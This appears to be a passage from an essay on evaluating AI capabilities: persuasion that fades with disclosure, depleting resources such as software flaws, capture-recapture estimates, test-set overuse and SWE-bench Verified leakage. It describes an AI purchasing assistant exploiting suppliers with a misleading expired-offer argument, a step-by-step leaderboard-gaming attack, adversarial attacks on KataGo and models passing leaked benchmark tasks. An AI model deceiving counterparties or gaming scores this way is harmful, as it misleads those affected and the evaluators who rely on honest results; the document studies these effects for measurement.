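The 5-point average fall includes people who had not chosen a sponsored book. In the group where 61.2% had chosen one, the fall among those people could have been as much as 8 points if they accounted for all of it. More importantly, the shoppers did not go back to the AI for a second book, so the study shows that one choice survived disclosure but doesn't test whether the AI would persuade the same people again.

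A separate group provides better evidence on that question. Salvi and colleagues warned these shoppers beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled the sponsored books. Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, and the fall from 61.2% was not statistically significant. The odds fell by about 21%, well within the range that Fan and colleagues found for their tutorial, so the two results conflict less than they may seem to. The warning may have had a modest effect that the shopping study was too small to confirm.

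*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it less likely that the AI's success in the quiz depended on weak human competition. However, the experts were competing with the AI rather than listening to it, so the result does not show that experienced listeners are easy to persuade.

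### Three ways a feat can age

A feat may work less well on people who have already experienced it, work less well as others hear about it, or keep working even after people are told about it. The claim evaluators can make depends on which of these happens.

If a feat becomes less effective only on people who have experienced it themselves, newcomers stay as easy to persuade as before. Claude's shrinking advantage in the quiz probably fits this pattern, since the quiz takers learned from their own conversations. A claim about first-time users would then remain true even as other users gained experience.

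Word of mouth can make a feat fail even with people who have never met the system. The tutorial experiment suggests that AI persuasion is at least partly vulnerable to this. The expired offer is a clearer case, because one clerk could send a single email describing it to every supplier in the trade directory. A claim that a feat works on first-time users therefore also needs to include the date of the test.

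When a feat still works on people who have been told about it, the claim need not be limited to people who haven't. The sponsored books come closest to this. Few shoppers would have learned much from experience alone, because fewer than a quarter of those facing an undisclosed sales pitch noticed any bias.

A game-playing system may do well against newcomers but worse once players share a way to beat it. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, its system for the team video game Dota 2. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The 3,193 teams that took part played little more than two games each on average, so the win rate mainly reflects play against teams with almost no experience of the system. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. The event lasted four days, too short to show whether their methods would have spread.

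In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained a program to defeat KataGo, which was far stronger than any human player. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat KataGo consistently. Researchers later strengthened Go programs against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat them. KataGo can still beat the best human players if they play in the ordinary way, so it is fair to call it "superhuman" as long as the description is limited to opponents who play that way.

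### A test that separates the patterns

To tell the patterns apart, evaluators have to vary personal experience and second-hand knowledge separately. Suppose they are testing a shopping assistant that promotes a randomly chosen fifth of a book catalogue, as in the study by Salvi and colleagues. Shoppers who were not influenced would then choose a promoted book about 20% of the time.

The evaluators randomly divide shoppers into four groups and prepare each group differently. A week later, everyone chooses a book with the promoting assistant. The table uses invented results to show the share who choose a promoted book under each pattern.

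| Preparation a week earlier | Fades with personal experience | Fades as word spreads | Survives disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with a neutral assistant | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Shop with the promoting assistant | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Read another shopper's account of how it promotes books | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Shop with the promoting assistant, then read the account | 45% | 45% | 60% |

Real results may be a mixture. If only the last group becomes harder to persuade, people need both experience and an explanation to resist persuasion, as the Czech study of feedback suggests.

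The evaluators need about 510 shoppers per group, or roughly 2,050 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in any one prepared group. This accounts for three comparisons with the newcomers, each at a significance level of 1.67%. With more shoppers, they could also have half of each group meet a different assistant, with another selling style, on the test day. If experienced shoppers resist both assistants equally, they have become wary of AI sellers in general, but if they resist only the familiar one, they have learned its habits.

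To see how fast word spreads through a whole population, which a one-week experiment can't show, a company can keep the model and prompts fixed and compare first-time customers month by month. If newcomers in December are harder to persuade than newcomers in January, word has probably spread. If only returning customers are harder to persuade, they have probably learned from their own experience. The comparison is fair only if the newcomers are otherwise similar. The workshop, for example, should have its purchasing assistant approach new suppliers in random order. Otherwise it might try the most generous ones first and mistake the later refusals for a sign that word has spread.

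## Counting resources that can run out

If new suppliers begin refusing the purchasing assistant, word of the expired offer may have spread. The assistant may also have run out of suppliers with a badly written rule, or spent the money the workshop gave it. Getting a discount this way requires money, a badly written rule and a clerk who hasn't heard the argument, and all of these can run out. A success rate measured while they are plentiful is a poor guide to the total number of discounts the workshop will get, which depends on how much of each resource is left and how quickly each use consumes it.

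### What a feat uses up

Some resources are replenished, such as computing time, which a company gets more of each day, and people who have never talked to a chatbot, since there are new ones every month. Other resources, such as money and unsolved problems, get used up. For example, each Erdős problem that GPT-6 Astra solved left one fewer for the next model.

Other resources lose their value when people learn about the method. An intruder can use a software flaw until the software's maker repairs it, and the repair protects every updated computer, including those that nobody attacked. A market anomaly, a pattern in share prices that a trader can profit from, shrinks as other traders copy the trade.

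When a method stops working, an evaluator can find out which kind of resource has run out by waiting and trying again, and by trying with a fresh unit of the resource, such as a new budget, another problem or a supplier the system has never approached:

| Kind of resource | Same unit after a wait | Fresh unit | Copy of the original state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refills | Works | Works | Works |
| Gone once used | Fails | Works | Works |
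| Loses its value once known | Fails | Fails | Works |

If the system also fails on a copy of the original state, the system has probably changed. Each check needs several attempts, because a method that works 60% of the time will fail a single attempt 40% of the time, but will fail five in a row only about 1% of the time.

The workshop's eleven refusals show only that waiting didn't help. The assistant never tried a new supplier, so we can't tell whether one manager had corrected one rule or word had spread to the whole trade.

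An evaluator who doesn't want to wait for a method to fail can use it heavily in one region and lightly in a similar one. If the success rate falls only in the heavily used region, the system is using up something local. If it falls equally in both, information is probably spreading between them.

A system's success rate can also fall because it tends to solve the easy problems first. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 10 problems and a 1% chance of solving each of 90 others. On its first pass through all 100, it solves about 8.9. On a second pass, through the unsolved problems, it solves about 2.5, and on a third about 1.2, so its success rate drops from 8.9% to 2.7% to 1.4%. The model's ability hasn't changed, and a rerun on the original 100 problems would again give about 8.9%.

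### A method that works until word spreads

Suppose the expired-offer argument works on 60% of the suppliers with a careless price-matching rule, and the assistant approaches a new one each time. Each time the assistant uses the argument, there is also a 2% chance that someone prints a warning in the trade newsletter. If that happens, every supplier corrects its rule and the argument never works again.

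The chance that the argument still works at the first use is 1, at the second 0.98, at the third 0.98², and so on. The expected number of successes in N uses is therefore

0.6 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^(N−1)) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.98^N) / 0.02

| Uses | Successes predicted by the 60% rate | Expected successes | Chance that no warning has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 67% |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 36% |
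| 100 | 60 | 26 | 13% |
| 500 | 300 | 30 | less than 0.01% |

A test of 20 uses can't reliably reveal the problem. The difference between 10 and 12 successes could easily be luck, and two-thirds of such tests produce no warning, so the record looks like that of a method that lasts forever. By the same arithmetic that limits a success rate after repeated failure, 20 uses without a warning are compatible with a disclosure chance of up to 13.9% per use. At that rate the argument would bring only about four more discounts. To have a 95% chance of seeing a warning when the true rate is 2%, the workshop would need 149 uses. Reruns in a simulation won't reveal the problem either, unless the engineers program someone in it to read the newsletter.

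As N grows, the expected total approaches p/d, where p is the success rate and d is the chance of disclosure per use. Here that limit is 0.6/0.02, or 30. Raising the success rate to 90% would increase it to 45, and halving the chance of disclosure instead would increase it to 60.

The success rate may not affect the expected number of discounts. Suppose that refusals attract no attention, and each success has a 2% chance of causing a warning because someone notices the missing $400. The expected total is then 1/0.02, or 50 discounts, whatever the success rate, although a more persuasive assistant would reach that total sooner.

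### When new arrivals keep a feat going

A warning may reach only some suppliers, and new ones may open. Suppose that a new suppliers with the careless rule appear each month and the assistant makes u uses a month. Each use alerts the supplier concerned and, on average, w others who had not heard. The number of suppliers who don't know the argument then changes each month by

a − u(1 + w)

The assistant can keep going indefinitely only if this is not negative, which means

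u ≤ a / (1 + w)

If each use has a 2% chance of causing a warning that reaches 200 new people, w is 4, and each use consumes five suppliers on average. With ten new suppliers a month, the assistant can sustain two uses a month, which yield an average of 1.2 discounts.

It can go faster for a while by drawing on the existing stock. If it starts with 500 suppliers who haven't heard the argument and always chooses one of them, it could use the argument four times a month. The stock would fall by ten suppliers a month and last 50 months. The success rate would stay at 60% throughout, so someone who watched only that rate would not notice that the stock was running out.

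These figures are averages, but a single warning can remove many suppliers at once, and it can use up the whole stock once fewer than 200 are left. New suppliers also help only if they have not already heard a warning. If a fraction h of them have not, the limit becomes ha/(1 + w). A permanent notice in a trade directory that every new supplier reads would reduce the limit to zero.

### Estimating how much is left

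The workshop has no list of careless rules, just as a software company has no list of the flaws it has yet to find. It can estimate the number from how often separate searches find the same thing. Suppose one search finds 30 careless rules, another finds 24, and 12 appear in both. The second search found 12 of the first search's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the rules there are, the total is 24/0.4, or 60. In general,

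N = N_A × N_B / N_AB

where N_A and N_B are the numbers found by each search and N_AB is the number found by both. Ecologists call this capture and recapture, because they mark the animals they catch and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applied the formula to two incomplete records of deaths.

With more than two searches, evaluators can use the Chao1 estimator. It adds to the number of distinct finds an estimate of how many items nobody has found:

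Chao1 = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

S is the number of distinct items found, f₁ is the number found exactly once, and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. If ten runs produce 40 distinct items, 20 of them found once and 10 found twice, the estimated total is 40 + 20²/(2 × 10) = 60, so about 20 items are still missing.

*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) shows how to derive the formula by assuming that every item turns up λ times on average and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for rare, independent events). If f₀ is the number of items never seen, then f₁/f₀ should be about λ and f₂/f₁ about λ/2. Eliminating λ gives f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂). Chao2, a version for repeated runs, multiplies the f₀ term by (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of runs, which lowers the answer from 60 to 58.

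The rare finds also indicate whether more searching is worthwhile. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. One of the methods, the Good–Turing estimator, estimates the chance that the next sighting is something new as f₁/n, where n is the total number of sightings. If the other ten finds turned up five times each, n is 90 and the chance is 22%. A related formula predicts that another 90 sightings would reveal about 13 of the missing 20.

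### How the estimates go wrong

AI runs break most of the assumptions behind the two-search formula, which are that nothing joins or leaves the stock between searches, that evaluators can recognise an item they have already found, that the searches are independent, and that every item is equally easy to find.

Two runs of the same model tend to miss the same items. When items found in one source are more likely to appear in another, the estimate of the total is too low, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains for hospital records. Differences in how hard items are to find also lower the estimate, so statisticians treat Chao1 as a lower bound when samples are large.

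In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) show how large the blind spots can be. They took 95 real software flaws that their company's AI system had found and gave ten cheaper models four attempts at each. On average, one attempt found 68% of what four found, and repeated attempts agreed with each other more than independent ones would. When the models had a written briefing on the code, 21 flaws were found by all ten, and 11 were missed by all ten in every attempt. Four more attempts by each model without the briefing found only one of those 11. One attempt each by four different models found 68 flaws, slightly more than the 65 that the best model found in four attempts. The models also had the advantage of knowing which files to read.

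Errors can also make the estimate too high. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, notes that unknowingly counting the same child twice inflates the total. An AI run that describes a known flaw in new words can inflate it in the same way. False finds are worse, because they tend to turn up only once. If 10 of the 20 single finds in the earlier example are mistakes, removing them lowers the estimate from 60 to 30 + 100/20, or 35. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a case in which a sample turned up 391 documents and Chao1 overestimated the size of the full collection at about 1,498.

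The method also assumes that the chance of finding each item stays the same during the search. Böhme forecast how much of a program a fuzzer would reach, and most forecasts were within a percentage point. But one forecast, made after ten minutes, was that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% by the fifteenth minute. It reached 83.3% because it had used its early discoveries to search better. AI agents that keep notes can exceed forecasts in the same way.

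Even a good estimate covers only what that searcher could find. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same AI scan of an image-processing program ten times. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together the runs reported 243 distinct ones, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. The Chao2 estimator gave a total of about 302. But developers later disclosed 21 real flaws in that version, and 16 of them never reached the model because an earlier stage of the scanner had no rule for them or had filtered them out. The researchers had not confirmed the 243 suspected flaws, so 302 is an estimate of how many flaws this scanner would eventually report, real or not.

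### How long software flaws stay undiscovered

The best-known evidence on real depletion is a study by the research organisation RAND, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), of about 200 software flaws that the software's makers did not know about when someone first found them. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years. According to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and about a quarter lasted a decade or more, with no pattern that would have helped predict which. The chance that someone else finds a given flaw is about 5.7% a year, according to RAND's summary, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017).

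A steady 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years, so the two figures can't describe a single constant rate. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the collection was small and possibly atypical, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. Intelligence agencies may have found some of the flaws without disclosing them.

RAND's figures also show something the newsletter model leaves out, which is that a method can stop working while nobody is using it. If it has a chance h of failing in any year regardless of use, and someone uses it u times a year, the expected total is roughly

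p × u / (h + u × d)

If suppliers also corrected their rules on their own at 5.7% a year, the assistant would get about 23 discounts in total at ten uses a year, but only eight at one use a year. Using the method less often reduces disclosure, but suppliers would still make their own corrections at the same rate.

By 2026, AI had probably shortened the life of many software flaws. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (2026) that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day. Most were now correct, and every day different people reported the same bug, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, blamed the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (announcement quoted in Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). He regards bugs found by AI as more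 or less public already, according to Tom's Hardware.

These duplicates are weak evidence that few flaws remain, because people using the same tools don't search independently and may all miss the same flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six flaws associated with Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. A flaw that only the strongest systems can find may remain unknown to people using weaker ones for a while.

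The stock of flaws can also grow. *X.js* (2026), a study of flaws in JavaScript packages, reports that almost half of the year's security notices concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. In every year up to 2024, the share was at most 10%. The notices may describe old flaws that AI tools had only just found, or new ones that AI coding tools had introduced. Capture and recapture would treat both kinds as part of one closed stock, although only the new flaws add to it.

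### Market patterns after publication

Measurement is cleaner in finance because share prices are available from before and after a discovery. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 patterns that academic papers claimed could predict share returns. They compared returns during the years each paper studied, after its data ended, and after its publication.

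Returns were 26% lower in the period after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that had earned 1% a month would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%. The first fall happened before most traders could have read the paper, so McLean and Pontiff attribute at most that much to luck and selective searching. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to people trading on the published results. Testing an AI method on fresh cases before anyone has heard of it would likewise help show whether its first success was luck or relied on an opportunity that later ran out.

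The patterns did not vanish, and returns remained higher in shares that were risky or hard to trade, where copying costs more. Disclosure may therefore reduce a method's success rate without ending it. If a newsletter warning cut the success of the expired-offer argument from 60% to 25%, the expected total over 500 uses would be

0.25 × 500 + (0.60 − 0.25) × 50 = 142.5

instead of 30. For a method in long use, the success rate after disclosure can matter far more than the rate before it.

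### Businesses that can go bankrupt

A company can have a method that works most of the time and still run out of money. Imagine an AI system that runs a shop and each week gains $100 with a probability of 60% or loses $100 with a probability of 40%. It makes $20 a week on average. If it has k hundred dollars and must close when it reaches zero, the chance that it eventually does so is

(0.4 / 0.6)^k

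That is 67% if it starts with $100, 13% with $500 and 1.7% with $1,000. The system and its weekly success rate are the same in each case.

Several benchmarks test whether AI agents can keep a simulated business running. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents manage a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled the ordering well in its best run, but its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days because of an early mistake about a delivery. It acted as though its stock had arrived when it had not, searched for a support team that did not exist, and announced that it was closing the business. When fees continued, it sent an emergency message to complain.

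*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year, three times each. Only three models consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with an average of $1.27 million. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), most leading models at the time struggled to get through 500 simulated days without going bankrupt.

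Reruns work well here because the evaluator can restore the model's money and start again, but many are needed. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) ran each of 18 models through five simulated years. A model that stayed solvent in all five could still have a bankruptcy rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After only three successful runs, that limit is 63%.

The average also depends on how a benchmark treats bankrupt runs. *E-Commerce Bench* closes a business on its tenth consecutive day with a negative bank balance and keeps the result in the average. Suppose five runs multiply the starting money by 4, 3, 3, 0 and 0. The average is 2. Leaving out the two failures would raise it to 3.3, but no owner could expect that return, because nobody knows in advance which runs will fail.

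### Ability without opportunity

On Jaster's account, a system that runs out of the resource a capability depends on loses only the specific ability and keeps the capability. A locksmith who can open one old make of lock still has that skill after someone scraps the last such lock, but will never again have a chance to use it.

This answer is too generous to a system whose only skill was using the resource. A trader who knew only one market pattern made money while it lasted. After the pattern disappears, it sounds false to say that she can make money in the stock market, and it is of little use to her clients that she still could if the pattern came back.

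The two descriptions are about different capabilities, using a method and finding new methods. Evaluators can measure the second. In the newsletter example, a method lasts 50 uses on average. If the assistant then needs 25 failed attempts on average before it hits on another argument as good, its long-run success rate is

0.6 × 50 / (50 + 25) = 40%

An assistant that never finds another has a long-run rate of zero. Both would look identical in their first 20 uses.

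Counting opportunities separately from successes also helps. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for AI agents, assesses both the opportunities available and the decisions that capture them. If an assistant took 120 of 200 available discounts last year and 30 of 50 this year, its discounts fell by 75% but its capture rate stayed at 60%. The assistant is as good as it was, but the market has shrunk. If it had taken only 10 of the 50, either its skill would have declined or the remaining discounts would have been harder to get. Rerunning last year's opportunities could show which.

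If a model can't repeat a success only because the opportunity is gone, that is weak reassurance for a safety assessment. Repairing every flaw the model has used removes those opportunities but doesn't reduce its skill at finding flaws. A customer has the opposite concern, because the skill earns nothing when there is nothing left to use it on. Evaluators should therefore say which capability they mean and whether opportunities to use it remain.

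### What to report

When a task uses up a limited resource, its success rate needs to be reported with the budget, the remaining stock, the rate of use, and the success rate by order of attempt. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) asks for similar details when companies announce flaws found by AI, including the number of runs, the cost of failed runs, the number of distinct flaws found, and total spending.

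Averages easily hide how success changes over successive attempts. In the newsletter model, the expected success rate is 38% over the first 50 uses, 14% over the next 50 and 5% over the 50 after that. Each individual method works about 60% of the time until a warning appears and never after that, so its decline is sudden rather than gradual. Evaluators should therefore publish the sequence of results as well as the averages.

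After ten months of using the argument on suppliers who had not heard it, the workshop might report:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Budget | $80,000 of orders and $600 of computing, including failed attempts |
| Rate of use | 4 suppliers a month, 40 in all |
| Discounts, in order of attempt | 6 of the first 10, then 6, 7 and 5 |
| Warnings | 1, which reached 190 suppliers |
| Suppliers who had not heard the argument | about 500 at the start, 100 arrivals, about 370 left |

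The success rate is steady at 60%, but the stock has fallen by 130. At that pace, it will last about 28 more months. This forecast is rough because it depends on a single warning. One warning in 40 uses is compatible with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 13% per use, and two more warnings like the first could use up the stock.

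## Tests that are used up by testing

Evaluators can run out of unused test questions, just as the workshop can run out of suppliers who haven't heard its assistant's argument. A question shows what a system can do only if nobody has trained the system on the answer or adjusted it to suit that question. Evaluators therefore keep some questions from developers, as a held-out test. New questions are expensive to write, so evaluators reuse the ones they have.

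A test question can lose its value when people outside the evaluation learn the question or even just the scores. Rerunning a finished model does not in itself cause this. Even a thousand runs in a sandbox do no harm if the questions and results stay private.

Once a test's questions are public, people copy them, discuss them and post solutions online. A company then collects those web pages as training text for its next model. That model answers partly from memory, so its score rises even if its skill has not improved.

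Repeatedly reporting scores can make a test less reliable even when the questions stay secret. Suppose a developer submits a system, sees a score of 70%, changes a setting and submits again. She keeps the change if the score goes up and drops it if not. Some of the increases are luck, but she keeps those changes too. After many rounds, her system does better on these questions than on others of the same kind. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this adaptive overfitting and warns that a test set used this way can never again be a test set in the strict sense.

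### The best of a hundred equal systems

Suppose 100 systems all have a true success rate of 70% and take the same test of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 2.05 points, so some systems score above 70% by luck and others below. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will on average be 2.51 standard errors above the true rate, or about 75.1%, even though the system that earned it is no better than the rest.

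| Number of equal systems | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Best score on 500 questions | Best score on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 76.6% | 71.5% |

The 100 systems could just as well be 100 versions from one developer. On 500 new questions, the winner would average 70% again.

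Real systems tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, as the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests. If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of ρ, the best score's excess over the true rate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 systems would exceed the true rate by about 2.6 points instead of 5.1.

The workshop's test plan has the same weakness. An assistant with a true success rate of 70% will rarely pass, but if the engineers try ten versions with that same rate and their errors are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will pass.

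### Learning from the scores

A developer who uses each score to design the next submission can inflate the result much further. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions with hidden answers:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than a coin flip, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On 500 questions, 100 random lists produce a final list that scores about 60%, and 400 lists produce one that scores about 69%. On new questions, either would still get 50%.

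With k submissions on n questions, this attack creates an error that grows like √(k/n), whereas picking the best of k systems finished before testing creates an error that grows only like √(log k / n). Few developers would attack a leaderboard on purpose, but a developer who keeps every change that raises the score exploits the same information more slowly.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the attack is weaker when each question has many possible answers. It would hardly work on a programming benchmark, because random code would fail nearly every task and an attacker would learn almost nothing from the scores.

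### Leaderboards that reveal less

Theorists have designed ways to reuse a test safely by giving developers less information. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes one called a reusable holdout. The developer has her own practice questions, drawn from the same population as the hidden test questions. When she asks about a system, a program compares the system's scores on the two sets. If the system scores 70% on the practice questions and 69% on the hidden ones, the program only confirms that the scores agree. If it scores 80% and 70%, she has overfitted to the practice set, and the program returns a figure with random noise added.

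With n hidden questions, the program can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times it detects overfitting grows no faster than n². Queries still use up the test, but mainly when a developer's practice score is misleading. The tradeoff is that the developer learns very little from each query. The method also doesn't work for a benchmark without a matching set of practice questions.

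Blum and Hardt's Ladder works without one. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its worst-case error grows like

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 on a 500-question test multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's expression by only about 13%. In simulated attacks on 4,000 hidden answers, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance alone, while the ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly.

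The drawback is that developers can't see small improvements. One version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference, which would be 2.05 points for the two programming assistants. A developer whose system had really improved by one point would usually see no change. The formal guarantee is also weak for small tests. With 100 submissions on 500 questions, the expression above equals 0.28, or 28 points, before multiplying by the constant that the formula leaves out.

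A developer can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### How much harm reuse has done

In practice, tuning to scores has often done much less damage than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Kaggle computes its public leaderboard from one part of the hidden data and the final ranking from another part that contestants get no scores on. After 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the leading entries had similar scores on both parts, and chance could explain the differences. A later study of fresh data from about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021).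 *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that tune a model's settings automatically and found no overfitting from the tuning in about 60% of runs.

One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, may be that developers in effect follow the Ladder's rule voluntarily, using the leaderboard only to check whether a new system is well ahead of their last one. The best entries in the photo contest also made similar mistakes, which limits how far ahead luck can put any one of them.

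These results are only partly reassuring for tests of AI agents. The photo contest had 3,600 public test items, while many agent benchmarks have 500 tasks or fewer, so luck can inflate their best scores more. Kaggle also kept the answers secret, so we can't tell from its record what happens when answers leak.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified leaked because it uses bugs that programmers had already fixed, and both the bugs and the fixes were online before the benchmark existed. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024, when experts reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

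OpenAI gave two reasons, which have opposite effects on scores. One was faulty grading, which lowers a good model's score. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were not in the task description, such as a specific function name. Others checked for fixes to problems that the description didn't mention.

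The other reason was that answers had leaked, which inflates a model's score. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task to draw out what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

Leaks can also help a model pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for, so a programmer who had never seen the version of the software that introduced it could have fixed the bug and still failed. GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version had introduced it.

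If the 82 faulty tasks (59.4% of 138) were impossible to pass without leaked knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6% on the 500-task benchmark. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%. That is 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. The score alone can't show whether the model remembered the missing details, guessed them, or passed because the tasks were easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

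Proof that a model has seen some answers doesn't show how much of its score depends on them. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as leaked and recalculated the ten best published scores, which fell by up to 11.8% of their value. On tasks that should take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. These falls probably overstate the effect of memory, because the models might have solved some of the removed tasks without having seen the answers.

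To check for memorisation, *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes having a model solve the same problem several times in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution will come out the same each time. High repeatability would then be a warning sign, but a weak one for small repairs, because there may be only one natural way to write them.

### A gap of 77% to 36%

Updating a benchmark with recently reported software bugs avoids old leaks. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, write that leading models score about 77% on SWE-bench but only 36% on SWE-bench-Live, a continuously updated version. They cite this gap as evidence of possible leaks and a lack of robustness.

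The comparison is weak evidence. It is a single sentence based on two public leaderboards, with no check that the models, harnesses or difficulty were the same. The dates are also inconsistent. Raj and colleagues give the 77% as a figure for February 2026, but say they consulted the leaderboards in October 2024 and January 2025, before SWE-bench-Live came out in May 2025.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the new benchmark, includes a better comparison. With the same harness and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the 1,319 new tasks. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the two sets may not be equally hard.

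Differences in software explain little of the gap. The model solved 22.96% of the 216 new tasks from programs that the original SWE-bench also used, and 18.89% of the other new tasks. Chance could easily produce that difference, and even on the familiar programs the model scored 20 points lower than on Verified.

The size of the repairs could matter more. The model solved 48% of the new tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but under 10% of those that needed more than 100 lines or at least three files. Zhang and colleagues did not match the two sets for size. They also built the new set automatically, whereas experts had screened Verified for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, so the new set may contain more tasks whose tests reject correct repairs. Some of the 24-point gap probably comes from leaks, but measuring how much would require comparing old and new tasks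 of similar size that have passed the same screening.

### What each remedy costs

Evaluators can protect or replace a worn test in several ways, most of which make scores harder to compare:

| Remedy | Protects against | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Leaks, while the questions stay secret | Outsiders can't inspect or repeat the test |
| Limited submissions | Tuning to scores | Little, but developers get fewer official results |
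| Fresh questions | Leaks and tuning, until the questions age | Scores from different editions come from different tests |
| Questions from templates | Memorised answers | New versions may be harder or easier |
| Removing suspected leaks | Leaks that someone has detected | Companies that remove different questions report scores on different tests |

Private questions still become less useful if developers see many scores on them. They can also be expensive. OpenAI recommends private tasks written by experts and graded by trained reviewers, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Limiting submissions is cheaper and still tests everyone on the same questions, but it doesn't help if the questions are already public.

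The clearest drawback of fresh questions is that scores from different editions are hard to compare. SWE-rebench, another renewed programming benchmark, publishes an edition each month. In the January 2026 edition, which had 48 tasks, GPT-5.2 at medium effort scored 51.0% and the open model GLM-5 scored 42.1%, as AI-Radar (2026) reports. In the February edition, which had 57 tasks, they scored 64.4% and 62.8%, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. Neither model had necessarily improved, because the tasks were different and the organisers had also replaced a limit of 80 steps with a limit on the amount of text, as AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* explains. The gap between the two models also shrank, from 8.9 points to 1.6. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of roughly six or seven points.

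Evaluators can compare scores across editions of a test by running several older systems on the new questions, as long as those systems are still available. SWE-bench-Live adds 50 tasks a month but keeps two smaller sets frozen so that scores stay comparable. Like any other public test, the frozen sets become less reliable over time because newer models may have trained on the answers. The benchmark's maintainers have already warned that this may have happened with one Claude model, whose training data ran to July 2025.

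Templates can produce endless new versions of a test question, but the new versions may be harder than the originals, as with GSM-Symbolic. A model can also learn the template, and this counts as the claimed capability only if the claim is about problems of that form.

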